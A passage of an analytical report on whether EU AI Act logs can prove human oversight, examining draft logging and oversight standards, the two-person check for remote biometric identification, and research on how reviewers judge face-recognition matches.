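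The draft also links the required level of traceability to the harm a system could cause. The provider must decide what level suits the intended purpose, then answer a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. The first question is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The public sample ends partway through the table's first row, so the other levels are not public.

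That row could matter a lot in hiring. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected is unaware of it. An applicant might learn two years later, long after someone else had taken the job, that the software had marked down people of her age. A provider that treated this as irreversible harm would need to keep logs for much longer than the Act's six-month minimum. Those logs would include the recruiter's click only if the system had recorded it.

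### The draft's definition of traceability

Article 12 requires logs to make a system's functioning traceable but does not define traceability. A note in CEN's draft explains it as being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if it lets a competent authority or the provider verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

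This requires little information about people, as the four-line log from the hiring example shows. Its first two lines record that version 4.2 received CV-3187 and produced a score of 41. With those lines and the provider's documentation, an authority could perhaps check that this was the version on sale and that the employer was using it to screen job applicants. The authority could still make both checks if the software had never recorded the recruiter opening the page or clicking "Confirmed". On this reading, a log could achieve the traceability that Article 12 requires without supporting any of the six claims about oversight.

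A reasonable argument supports a more demanding reading. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions. Suppose the instructions for the hiring software allow a rejection letter to go out only after a recruiter has confirmed the rejection. If the software sends a letter without confirmation, the employer is arguably using it outside its intended purpose. To reveal this, a log would need to record confirmations and probably also when letters are sent.

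This argument works only when the provider has made human confirmation a condition of use. A provider could avoid the extra logging by describing review as good practice instead, so it would have a reason to write weaker instructions. Even on the demanding reading, the log would need to show only that someone confirmed the rejection, not that she had read the CV.

The note also lists only authorities and providers as those who verify the account. Employers and applicants may have other legal ways to obtain the logs, but the draft's test of sufficiency does not depend on what they would need to know.

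### Overrides and manual entries in ISO/IEC 24970

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes at least some of that standard's content part of the European requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standards bodies develop the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the AI Act.

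Human actions are more prominent in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version sent out for comment in November 2025. It gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry type. In the hiring log, such an entry would be good evidence that the recruiter responded to the output and was able to change it.

The draft's design rules require the system to log events in relation to inputs or outputs and "when caused or observed by the controllers or components of the AI system". A controller can be an authorised person who compares the system's output with what she expected and corrects it when they differ. A recruiter with permission to change scores seems to fit this description, and she causes an event when she clicks "Confirmed".

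But the provider selects the relevant events according to risk, and may consider which way of managing the risk is most efficient. It could plausibly log overrides and ignore confirmations, because overrides help its engineers find faults in the software. A recruiter who read 100 CVs carefully and changed five scores would then have the same five log entries as a colleague who opened only those five CVs and let the other 95 rejections go out without reading the CVs.

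The draft would at least require the provider's technical documentation, as applicable, to justify the criteria for deciding which events to log and to specify any interaction with human controllers. The documentation would also have to justify the accuracy of the timestamps. The six seconds between opening the page and clicking "Confirmed" are useful evidence only if the system records times to about the nearest second.

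The draft also allows users, operators and auditors to write log entries by hand, such as annotations and overrides. A recruiter could note what she found in a CV, but she could also write that note three weeks after the decision. The draft requires a timestamp for when the event happened, so the system might need a second timestamp, for when she wrote the note, to show the delay.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act's retention duty, which covers automatically generated logs, extends to manual entries. If the software stores a recruiter's comment when the recruiter saves it, the employer could reasonably treat the entry as part of the automatic log. That argument is weaker for a note that an auditor adds by hand a month later.

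Clause 7.4 of the draft, "Triggers from human oversight", might specify which human actions cause the system to create a log entry, but the public sample ends before that clause. VDE describes these triggers as interventions by users or operators, while the summary on the draft's sales page mentions manual interventions and audits. Neither description clearly covers a recruiter who reads a CV, agrees with the score and changes nothing. The clause itself may cover her, and the later version of the standard may differ from the 2025 text.

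### What is public of the human oversight draft

The third part of the European framework, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN published it for comment on 7 August 2026 and sells it from €105.20. Only the contents page, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is free. The clause titles on that page show the draft's subjects but not its requirements.

The titles divide oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary meaning of these terms, each measure would leave different records in a hiring system. In a retrospective review, for example, a recruiter might check last week's rejections. The log could show that she checked them, but also that the applicants had already received their rejection letters.

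With alert-triggered intervention, the software might alert a recruiter only when it could not read a CV properly. If an applicant's CV triggered no alert, her record would contain no human entries, even if everything had worked as planned. With continuous monitoring, a person might watch the average score for each job on a dashboard and never open an individual application. If the final standard accepts such measures for hiring, a system could have the presumption of conformity even though most of its rejections have no record of individual review.

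The draft has separate clauses on functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, all of which Article 14 requires a system to make possible. If the employer gives the recruiter access to these functions, that supports the claim that she could change the result. The software can log when she overrides a score, because the number changes, or reverses a rejection, because the applicant's status changes. But if she disregards the score, she might just close the page and decide from the CV, which leaves no entry unless the interface has a button for recording that she disregarded it.

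Another clause is titled "Reaction timeframe" and could relate to the time window that Janssen wants recorded. A clause on reviewing oversight assignments could help to show whether HR-07 was still an overseer in March. The titles do not show whether either clause requires a record, or whether a record would cover individual outputs. The draft also has clauses on remote biometric identification, including one on documentation.

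The contents page lists two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Testing would go further than the awareness mentioned in Article 14, and could produce better evidence than an on-screen warning. A provider might show trial users some deliberately wrong scores and count how often they accept them. If 30 out of 100 users accepted obviously wrong scores, a court would have good reason to be sceptical of a log entry that shows only a click. The court still could not tell whether HR-07 had deferred to the software over CV-3187. The testing clause's title does not specify who must do the testing or what result would be acceptable.

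ISO and IEC are also preparing general guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN sells the 2025 draft, *Information technology*.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

None of these drafts gives anyone a presumption of conformity yet.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, submitted for comment on 28 May 2026; forecast publication 30 May 2027 |
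| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft stage, reached in spring 2026; forecast publication in Europe 14 June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended on 16 February 2026 |
| Commission guidelines | High-risk requirements and deployers' duties | Planned; apparently not yet published |

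CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards, in April and August 2025, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still lists the logging and human oversight standards as under development.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the vote at the comment stage is positive, they can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 goes through this way, the list of events in its first edition could still omit human review, even if many commenters ask for it to be included. Publication at the end of May 2027 would leave about six months before the duties for hiring systems begin. In that time, the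 Commission would have to assess and cite the standard, and providers would have to adapt their logs.

The Commission's guidelines could help sooner. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission mentioned guidance as a way to fill gaps caused by the delay. It was not planning at that stage to write "common specifications", technical rules it can adopt itself when standards are missing or inadequate. Guidelines would not create a presumption of conformity, but they could explain deployers' duties under Article 26, which the requested standards do not cover. They could therefore address whether an employer should keep a record of each review.

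### The Ombudsman's request for more transparency

Few people outside the standards bodies can follow how the wording develops. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring an open process. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public, because the standards will have legal effects and influence fundamental rights. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

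The European Commission replied that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It therefore considers that a 2024 EU Court of Justice ruling requiring disclosure of standards with legal effects does not apply to drafts. The Commission also referred to a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is evidence against the claim of industry dominance, but the number of experts does not show who has the most influence on the text.

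The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November with no finding of maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

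More openness could affect what the logs record. The European Trade Union Confederation already takes part in the committee, but a small group representing rejected job applicants would probably have to buy the draft to see whether clause 5.5.6 covers human review. It still could not read the minutes to learn why the examples of events in the May 2026 draft omit changes involving users, because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies.

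## The two-person check on remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a human check of each remote biometric identification (RBI) result that a deployer acts on, and Article 12(3) requires a record of who made the check. RBI is the only use with both requirements, so if automatic logs can prove human review of any high-risk system's output, they should be able to do so here.

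### Which systems the rule covers

Both provisions apply to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, an RBI system must both compare faces or voices with a database and identify people without their active involvement. Verification compares one person with data supplied earlier to confirm that she is who she claims to be, as when a phone unlocks. Annex III excludes verification, and Kindt (2025) notes in *EU biometric data regulation* that the GDPR remains the main law for it.

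According to the European Commission, software that searches a broadcaster's archive for the faces and voices of public figures counts as RBI. So does a system that takes the image of a suspected burglar from a camera on private property and looks for him in a database. The Commission excludes a roadside check that compares a driver's fingerprint only with the print stored on his ID card. It also excludes police software that groups the faces in footage from a crime scene, provided nobody compares them with an external database, because grouping does not establish anyone's identity.

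Two of the examples concern stadiums. If cameras in the walls or ceiling film an incident and software then compares the faces with a database, that is RBI. A camera at the entrance that checks visitors against a ban list is not RBI, in the Commission's view, because visitors actively step in front of it to get in. Either system could mistake an innocent supporter for a banned one, but only the first would require the two-person check and a record of who made it. The distinction is open to criticism, because a visitor who has to pass a camera to reach her seat takes part only in a limited sense, and people on a ban list did not choose to be on it.

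RBI is real-time when the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, and post-remote otherwise. The Act bans most real-time use by police in publicly accessible spaces. Kindt points out that real-time use there for purposes other than law enforcement is not banned but is in principle high-risk. A shopping centre that scanned visitors' faces would therefore need two people to check each match before a guard approached anyone, assuming data protection law allowed the scanning.

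### What Article 14(5) requires

The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. As with other oversight measures, the provider can build the check into the system or leave it to the deployer to carry out.

"Action or decision" is broad. Stopping a shopper to ask her name would be an action even if the guard then apologised and let her go. But if a match appears and everybody ignores it, no check is required. The rule also protects only against false matches, because nobody has to check whether the system failed to recognise someone in the database.

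Both people have to confirm the match, so one refusal should stop the deployer from acting on it. The wording does not clearly prevent a deployer from asking more people until it has two confirmations. A log that kept only the names of those who agreed would not show the refusals.

The Act does not define "separately". It could mean only that each person clicks their own button, perhaps on the same screen, or that neither knows the other's answer. The second meaning fits the purpose better, because a checker who defers to a colleague adds little protection. But *Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. That person may have chosen the image and started the search, and may be hoping for a match.

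### The four minimum log items

Article 12(3) lists the minimum that an RBI system's logging capabilities must provide. Item (a) is the period of each use, with the date and time of its start and end. CEN's draft logging standard defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing biometric identification. On that definition, item (a) records when the system was running but not when reviewers checked its matches. If a system ran from 08:00 to 20:00, its log would show the same single start and end whether a reviewer checked a match at noon or the next morning.

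Item (b) is the reference database. Logging only its name may not be enough, because its contents can change. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) reports that in July 2021, Dutch police deleted 218,000 photos that they had wrongly included in their face-recognition database. The database still held more than 2.65 million photos at the end of that year. A log entry that only named the database would not show whether a match from June 2021 relied on one of the deleted photos.

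Item (c) is the input data for which the search led to a match, such as a still from a camera. The minimum does not expressly include the database photo the system matched to it, or the similarity score. The general duty in Article 12(2) may well require these, but an investigator who had only the four items would see only one of the two pictures the reviewers were supposed to compare.

The restriction to matches protects privacy. A camera in a railway station might scan 50,000 faces in a day, and keeping them all would create an archive of people nobody was looking for. But the restriction also limits what an auditor can check. Tracol reports that Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. The minimum log of a similar system could omit the images from every search that found no match, so an auditor could not use it to measure how often the system missed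 people. The auditor also could not see whether an operator had tried four edited versions of a blurry image before the fifth produced a match. The two reviewers might not know about the earlier attempts either, and would then trust the match more than they should.

Item (d) is the identification of the people involved in verifying the results under Article 14(5). An investigator can use it to ask those people what they did, check their training records and find out whether they were at work that day. But the item does not include when or for how long each person looked at the match, what was on the screen, or whether the second person knew the first one's answer.

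Item (d) does not require the log to include the reviewers' conclusions, either, because reviewers are involved in verifying a match whether they confirm or reject it. Most providers would probably record each reviewer's decision anyway. But suppose one deployer acted on a match that both reviewers had confirmed, and another acted on a match that both had rejected. The four items could be the same in both cases, so by Janssen's criterion no one could tell from them whether the deployer had complied with Article 14(5).

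### Two confirmations four seconds apart

In this invented example, someone throws a flare at a football game in April 2028. After the game, the club uses RBI to identify the person, under a national law that permits it. The software compares a still from a ceiling camera with the club's database of banned supporters and finds a match. Two security employees, with the user IDs SG-11 and SG-24, check the match, and the club extends the man's ban by five years.

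| Item | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| (a) Period of use | 17:58:00 to 18:45:00 |
| (b) Reference database | Stadium bans |
| (c) Input that led to a match | Still 0932, camera 14 |
| (d) People involved in verification | SG-11 and SG-24 |

The club's software also records when each person clicked "Confirm", which Article 12(3) does not list. SG-11 clicked at 18:21:07 and SG-24 at 18:21:11. The supporter says he was at home, and his lawyer asks how two people could have checked the match separately in four seconds. A log containing only the minimum would not have shown the four-second gap that prompted the lawyer's question.

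The table below tests both versions of the log against the six claims. Each claim has to hold for both employees.

| Claim | With the four minimum items | With the confirmation times added |
|---|---|---|
| The club assigned them as overseers | Not shown; the user IDs do not reveal a role or training | Not shown |
| They were able to change the result | Not shown | Not shown; the software may have offered no way to reject the match |
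| The system showed them the output | Plausible, since they took part in verification | Likely, but the log does not show which pictures they saw |
| They responded to it | They took part, but may have rejected the match | Shown, if each account belongs to one person |
| They examined the material behind it | Not shown | Not shown |
| They reached independent judgements | Not shown | Not shown, and the short gap gives some reason for doubt |

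The four seconds are weaker evidence than the lawyer suggests, because they measure the time between two clicks, not how long either employee looked. Both could have opened the match at 18:19 on separate computers, compared the pictures for two minutes and finished at almost the same moment. Or SG-24 could have opened it at 18:21:08 and clicked three seconds later. A log entry showing when each employee opened the match would distinguish these two cases.

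It would not help if SG-11 had said "that's him" across the room while both employees had the picture open, or if one employee had been logged in on two computers under both user IDs. The club could check its door-access records or shift rota for the second problem. The first would leave no trace in any software, so an investigator would have to interview the employees.

A two-person check therefore involves two kinds of independence. Each reviewer should be able to disagree with the system and with the other reviewer. To see why the second kind matters, suppose for illustration that each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. The chance that both wrongly confirm a false match is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second does given that the first has.

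If SG-11 and SG-24 make errors independently, both will confirm one false match in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If SG-24 always copies SG-11, both will confirm one in ten (0.1 × 1), and the second check achieves nothing. If SG-24 goes along with half of SG-11's mistakes, both will confirm one in twenty (0.1 × 0.5). The log contains two user IDs in all three cases.

Keeping the reviewers from speaking to each other removes one source of shared error, but they can still make the same mistake. If the banned man and the innocent supporter look very similar, both employees are likely to find the match convincing. Showing both of them a similarity score of 97% before they look could also incline them to accept it.

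### Whether recording the two checks is enough

Recital 73 states that the two-person requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that "it could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. A deployer could read this to mean that two log entries prove compliance.

A narrower reading is more convincing. The sentence appears beside a concern about burden, so it probably means that the log can replace extra paperwork, such as a form that both reviewers sign. The sentence also presupposes that two separate verifications took place. If SG-24 never looked at the pictures, his click would not be a verification, even if the system logged it automatically. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot remove a requirement from its articles, and this one says only that recording "could" be sufficient.

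The recital may support a fuller log than item (d) does alone. Item (d) concerns the identity of the people, whereas the recital refers to recording the verifications themselves. A provider that followed the recital would have reason to log each check separately, preferably with a time and a conclusion, instead of entering two names in a single field.

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision process "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" and should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. This is a more general reason not to treat the log entries as enough. Adding a second person doesn't ensure better outcomes either if the club asks each of them to clear 300 matches in an hour.

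### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. That judgement has to be made in law, so a police force cannot make it for itself. The Act doesn't specify what sort of law is needed, or whether it may exempt a whole police force or only particular situations.

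It is unclear whether any country has passed such a law. Member states must notify the European Commission of their rules on real-time police use within 30 days of adopting them, but Article 14(5) contains no similar duty, so an exemption in a national police act could go largely unnoticed. Member states also have no need to hurry, because the two-person requirement does not apply until December 2027.

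The recent proposals in Sweden and Finland focus on permission to use the technology. A committee of the Swedish parliament reported on a bill that would, from 1 July 2026, let police use real-time face recognition with permission from a prosecutor or court. The Swedish government's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) proposes an authorisation procedure for post-remote searches by the police, the security service and customs. The Finnish government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026) is a draft bill on the same kind of procedure. Permission to search is a separate issue from how many people must check a result, although a country could regulate both in one law.

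#### The duties that remain for police

A police force that has only one person checking matches, or none, still has other duties, which depend on whether it uses the system in real time or afterwards.

| | Real-time use in publicly accessible spaces (Article 5) | Post-remote use (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Before each use, from a court or independent authority; in urgent cases, police may start first and apply within 24 hours | Before use or within 48 hours, when police search for a particular suspect or convicted person |
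| If the authority refuses | Police stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs | Police stop at once and delete the linked personal data |
| Decisions with an adverse legal effect | Not based solely on the system's output | Not based solely on the system's output |
| Records and reports | Police notify the supervisory authorities of each use | Police document each use in the case file and report annually |

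The ban on relying "solely" on the output is the closest substitute for the two-person check, but it is weaker in two ways. It covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect, whereas Article 14(5) covers any action. An arrest would clearly have such an effect, but stopping a man in the street to ask his name might not. The ban also doesn't specify what else the decision must rest on. One officer's glance at the two photos might be enough, and so might a witness statement, even if nobody had compared the photos.

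The file for a post-remote search could be better evidence than the log if the officer writes down which photos she compared, which features persuaded her and what other evidence she had. But Article 26(10) requires police to document only each use of the system, not each person's review, and it does not prescribe what the entry must contain, so "Face search run, suspect identified" might be enough.

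The deletion rules could also destroy evidence that the check took place. Suppose police start a real-time search in an emergency and stop a woman because of a false match, and a judge then refuses authorisation. The police must delete all the data and results. This protects everyone the cameras scanned, but it could erase the image and the reviewers' names, which the woman would need to find out who checked the match. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may not prevent this, because other EU rules can override it. Police could perhaps keep a record of the reviewers' actions without any biometric data, but the phrase "all the data" could be read to cover that record too.

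It is also unclear what item (d) requires where the exception applies. The exception removes the requirement for two people to verify a match but does not mention Article 12(3), so the system presumably still needs a field for the reviewers. However, a police force could argue that it may leave the field empty even when one officer did check the match, because item (d) covers people involved in verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)", and that verification is no longer compulsory. The better view is that the force should record the officer's name, because the logging duty has no police exception.

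Under the transitional rule for public authorities, a police force that keeps an existing system without significant design changes may have until August 2030, instead of December 2027, to deal with these questions. By Tracol's count, police in 16 member states already used face recognition on footage after an incident. The ban on real-time use and its conditions have applied since February 2025.

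EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, argues that police may not use post-remote systems until their country has updated its law to meet the Act's conditions. Article 26(10) does not state this as plainly as Article 5 does for real-time use. EDRi also notes that member states may adopt stricter rules. A country could therefore refuse to use the exception and require the two checkers to work without seeing each other's answers.

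#### Is the exception justified?

The most persuasive reason to exempt police and border authorities from the two-person check is time. If a station camera recognises a man suspected of abducting a child, his train may leave before a second trained person has looked at the match. A small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night, but that officer can often correct a false match within minutes by talking to the traveller and looking at her passport. Supporters can also point out that police, unlike private users such as football clubs, need authorisation for many searches and may have to defend an identification in court.

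However, recital 73 justifies the two-person check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and these are usually worst in the areas where the exception applies. A false match at a stadium may keep someone out of football matches for a season, while one by police can lead to an arrest, and one in an asylum case could contribute to a refusal of protection.

The argument from urgency is also much weaker for post-remote searches. If detectives are working through week-old footage of a burglary, a second person can check the match the same afternoon. Yet Article 14(5) allows a law to exempt these searches from the two-person check too. Article 26(10) also requires no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which seems to cover a search for the unknown burglar in the Commission's example. If national law also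 removed the second check, police could identify a suspect from a camera image without a judge authorising the search or a second person reviewing the match.

The exception would be easier to defend if national laws limited it to urgent cases and required a second person to check the match as soon as possible afterwards. Police could still respond quickly to an abduction, and there would be a record of both reviews. Governments may not choose this, however. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation that found France had led a campaign to let police and border agencies get around the ban on RBI in public spaces, with support from Sweden, Finland, Italy and others. The campaign concerned the wider exemptions, so it does not show who wanted this one, but it suggests that several governments value flexibility for their police.

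### What the draft standards would add

CEN's unfinished drafts on logging and human oversight each have clauses on RBI, but only the titles of these clauses are public. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, covers the four minimum items in clause 5.6, under titles that closely follow the Act. The last is "Natural persons involved in review". The football club's log could show that both employees had confirmed the match if that clause required a time and a conclusion for each person, but not if it required only a user ID.

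The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, appears more ambitious. Its clause 5.8 on RBI begins with what CEN calls "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". A system could prevent these outputs by hiding the matched person's name until two accounts had confirmed the match. Releasing the name would then be evidence of two confirmations, if the provider could show that the block worked in that version of the software. If a single rejection kept the name hidden, that would also support the claim that each reviewer could change the result.

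A block cannot control what people do outside the software. An employee who recognised the face on the screen could telephone the gate before anyone had confirmed the match. The block might also encourage the second reviewer to click through quickly, because his colleagues would be waiting for his confirmation to see the name.

The draft's clause on "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" addresses the question that item (d) leaves most open. Such mechanisms could include hiding the first answer from the second reviewer, sending the match to someone the operator did not choose, or refusing two confirmations from the same computer. The clause's title does not show which of these, if any, the draft requires. A provider could also test reviewers by mixing in pairs of photos it knows show different people and checking whether the reviewers confirm them as matches.

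These mechanisms would change how the four-second gap is interpreted. If the software sent the match to both employees at 18:19 and hid each one's answer from the other, two confirmations at almost the same time would be unremarkable. If it showed SG-24 a message that SG-11 had already confirmed, the same gap would be a reason to suspect that SG-24 had copied SG-11. The log would be much more informative if it recorded how the software presented the match to each reviewer. The draft also has clauses on the review process and interface, on documentation, and on reviewers' competence, any of which might require some of this information.

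These requirements would apply to the design of the software, and a provider may sell the same product to football clubs and police forces. The provider would probably make the block a setting that police can switch off where a law exempts them. The log would need to record that setting. Otherwise, an investigator who assumed that the block was on could take the release of a suspect's name as proof that two people had confirmed the identification, even if nobody had.

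## How well people check face-recognition matches

Software can withhold a suspect's name until two people have clicked "Confirm", but it cannot ensure that they are right. People find it hard to tell whether two photos of strangers show the same person, even when they look carefully. If the log shows that SG-11 and SG-24, the two employees in the stadium example, confirmed a match that turned out to be wrong, the misidentified man's lawyer might argue that neither of them could have looked at the pictures. That argument works only if people who do look rarely make such mistakes.

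### Choosing from a list of similar faces

Face-recognition software used by police and passport offices often returns a list of candidates instead of a single match. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people choose from such lists. For each passport applicant, they used commercial software to find the most similar faces among more than a million Australian passport photos. Participants saw the applicant's photo above eight candidates and had to select the one showing the same person or answer that the applicant was not there. Half of the lists included another photo of the applicant, taken almost ten years earlier on average for adults.

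In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of the adult applicants and 39% of the children. The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups from the Australian Passport Office. Each participant judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
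| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without looking at the photos. That person would never have caught a fraudster, so the staff's checks had some value, but many of their answers were wrong.

The passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to their length of service. A personnel file showing that SG-11 has checked faces for ten years is therefore weak evidence that he is good at it. His score on a realistic test would be much better evidence of the competence that Article 14(5) requires, and White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by such tests.

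The specialist examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they selected the wrong person less often, which is the error a second check on a match is supposed to catch. However, only seven specialists took part, and the experiment could not show whether they made fewer of these errors because of training, talent or feedback from colleagues.

The software in this experiment is more than a decade old. Current systems are better at finding the right person, but that does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. A search of a million faces returns strangers who closely resemble the applicant, and White and colleagues suspect that this is why people did worse than in earlier studies with smaller sets of photos. They also point to evidence that people miss mismatches more often when mismatches are rare, so reviewers may become worse at noticing false matches if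 better software produces fewer of them.

People also make mistakes when they compare a photo with someone in person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them, and the officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. This somewhat weakens the argument that a border guard working alone can quickly correct a false match by looking at the traveller.

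### What a displayed verdict does to the reviewer

Reviewers usually know what the software has concluded before they look. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how that knowledge affects people's judgments. They asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to rate pairs of faces in a paper booklet on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the pair showed different people to absolutely certain that it showed the same person.

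One group received no other information. The researchers told a second group that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third group that a human had. They made up these judgments, labelling each pair "same person" in half of the labelled booklets and "different people" in the other half, so the labels gave no clue to the right answer. The analysis covered 12 pairs and the 343 volunteers who had correctly judged two separate pairs showing celebrities.

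| Label on the pair | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Pairs of the same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The comparison between 25% and 17% is the most reliable because the same volunteers saw both labels. The increase from 19% to 25% is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly.

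Howard and colleagues then asked whether the labels had made people look less carefully. They used signal detection theory, which measures two things separately. Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well a person tells matching faces from non-matching ones, and the criterion, *c*, is how much similarity they demand before answering "yes". If *H* is the share of matching pairs a person accepts and *F* is the share of non-matching pairs they accept, then *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve.

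The volunteers apparently distinguished matching from non-matching faces about equally well under both labels. Their sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference small enough to be chance. But they apparently needed less similarity to call two faces the same person when the label was "same person", as their criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. Middling judgements shifted by a full step on the scale, such as from "I am not sure" to somewhat certain of a match.

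This makes it hard to prove independent judgement from a log. If the log showed that SG-24 kept both pictures open for two minutes and zoomed in on the ears, that would be good evidence that he examined them. But the word "match" at the top of the screen could still have led him to accept a match on weaker evidence. This is another reason for the log to record what each reviewer could see before answering.

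A colleague's verdict seems to influence people checking a match as much as the software's does. Labels from other people and from a computer swayed volunteers about equally, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than distrusted a computer's (8%).

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the labels they saw were wrong half the time. Good software is right much more often, so following it can improve a reviewer's accuracy. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that help from software lets people catch more of the rare mismatches, although it can also bias them. An ideal reviewer would correct the software's mistakes and let it correct hers. The same paper concludes from the few earlier experiments that real reviewers fall far short of this.

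The more recent *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely on the software more when they have to hurry. It also describes an earlier study in which participants followed wrong labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels, so an on-screen warning about automation bias may do little. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the software's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. Blurry camera images, which reviewers need the most help with, might have a similar effect.

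### When a second reviewer helps

As the stadium example showed, a second reviewer protects best against false matches when the two reviewers err independently. The next example includes true matches as well. Suppose each reviewer confirms 70% of true matches and 20% of false ones, roughly as Howard's volunteers did without labels. The system produces 100 true and 100 false matches, and the deployer acts on a match only if both reviewers confirm it.

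| How the second reviewer decides | True matches both confirm | False matches both confirm | Share of confirmed matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 49 | 4 | 92% |
| By copying the first | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Separately, but the same faces fool both | 49 | 8 | 86% |

If each of two reviewers accepts 20% of false matches, 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both when they judge independently, but 20% do when the second reviewer copies the first. The log shows the same two names in either case.

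The last row puts a number on the mistakes that reviewers share even when they work separately. Here half of the false matches are so poor that they fool nobody, while the other half fool 40% of reviewers. The average is still 20%, but both reviewers now confirm 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 of the false matches, which is 8%. (The row leaves the figure for true matches at 49 for simplicity.)

The table also shows that two independent reviewers reject 51 of the 100 true matches, whereas a single reviewer rejects 30. A police force that loses half of its correct leads may be tempted to let the second reviewer see the first one's answer. That would let through more matches, both true and false.

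Evidence from real pairs is mixed. Howard and colleagues summarise a study by Dowsett and Burton in which people worked in pairs to match faces. Pairing helped, but the pairs did no better than their better member could alone, or did worse than they would have if the partners' errors had been independent.

Combining answers given separately looks more promising. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports an experiment in which the combined responses of one examiner and the leading algorithm were right every time, though neither was perfect alone. One test doesn't show that the method would be free of errors in police work, but it suggests that the software can be more useful if the examiner answers without seeing its result and someone else combines the two.

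Combining responses also differs from what Article 14(5) requires, because under that rule one reviewer's refusal blocks a match however confident the other is. Combining works best when reviewers give degrees of certainty, so a log that stored only "Confirm" would omit useful information. If the log included a rating from each reviewer, an investigator could see whether two confirmations were both near-certain or both hesitant.

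### How Dutch police use CATCH

The way the Dutch police use CATCH, their face-recognition system, comes closer to independent checking than anything the AI Act clearly requires. *Politie's Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking (2024)*, the police's guide to face comparison, describes the procedure. An expert first decides whether the image from an investigation is good enough, then loads it into CATCH and corrects obvious errors, such as a wrongly placed eye. The software returns the most similar faces from a database of suspects and convicted people. The expert sees only the faces and a reference number, without names or arrest details.

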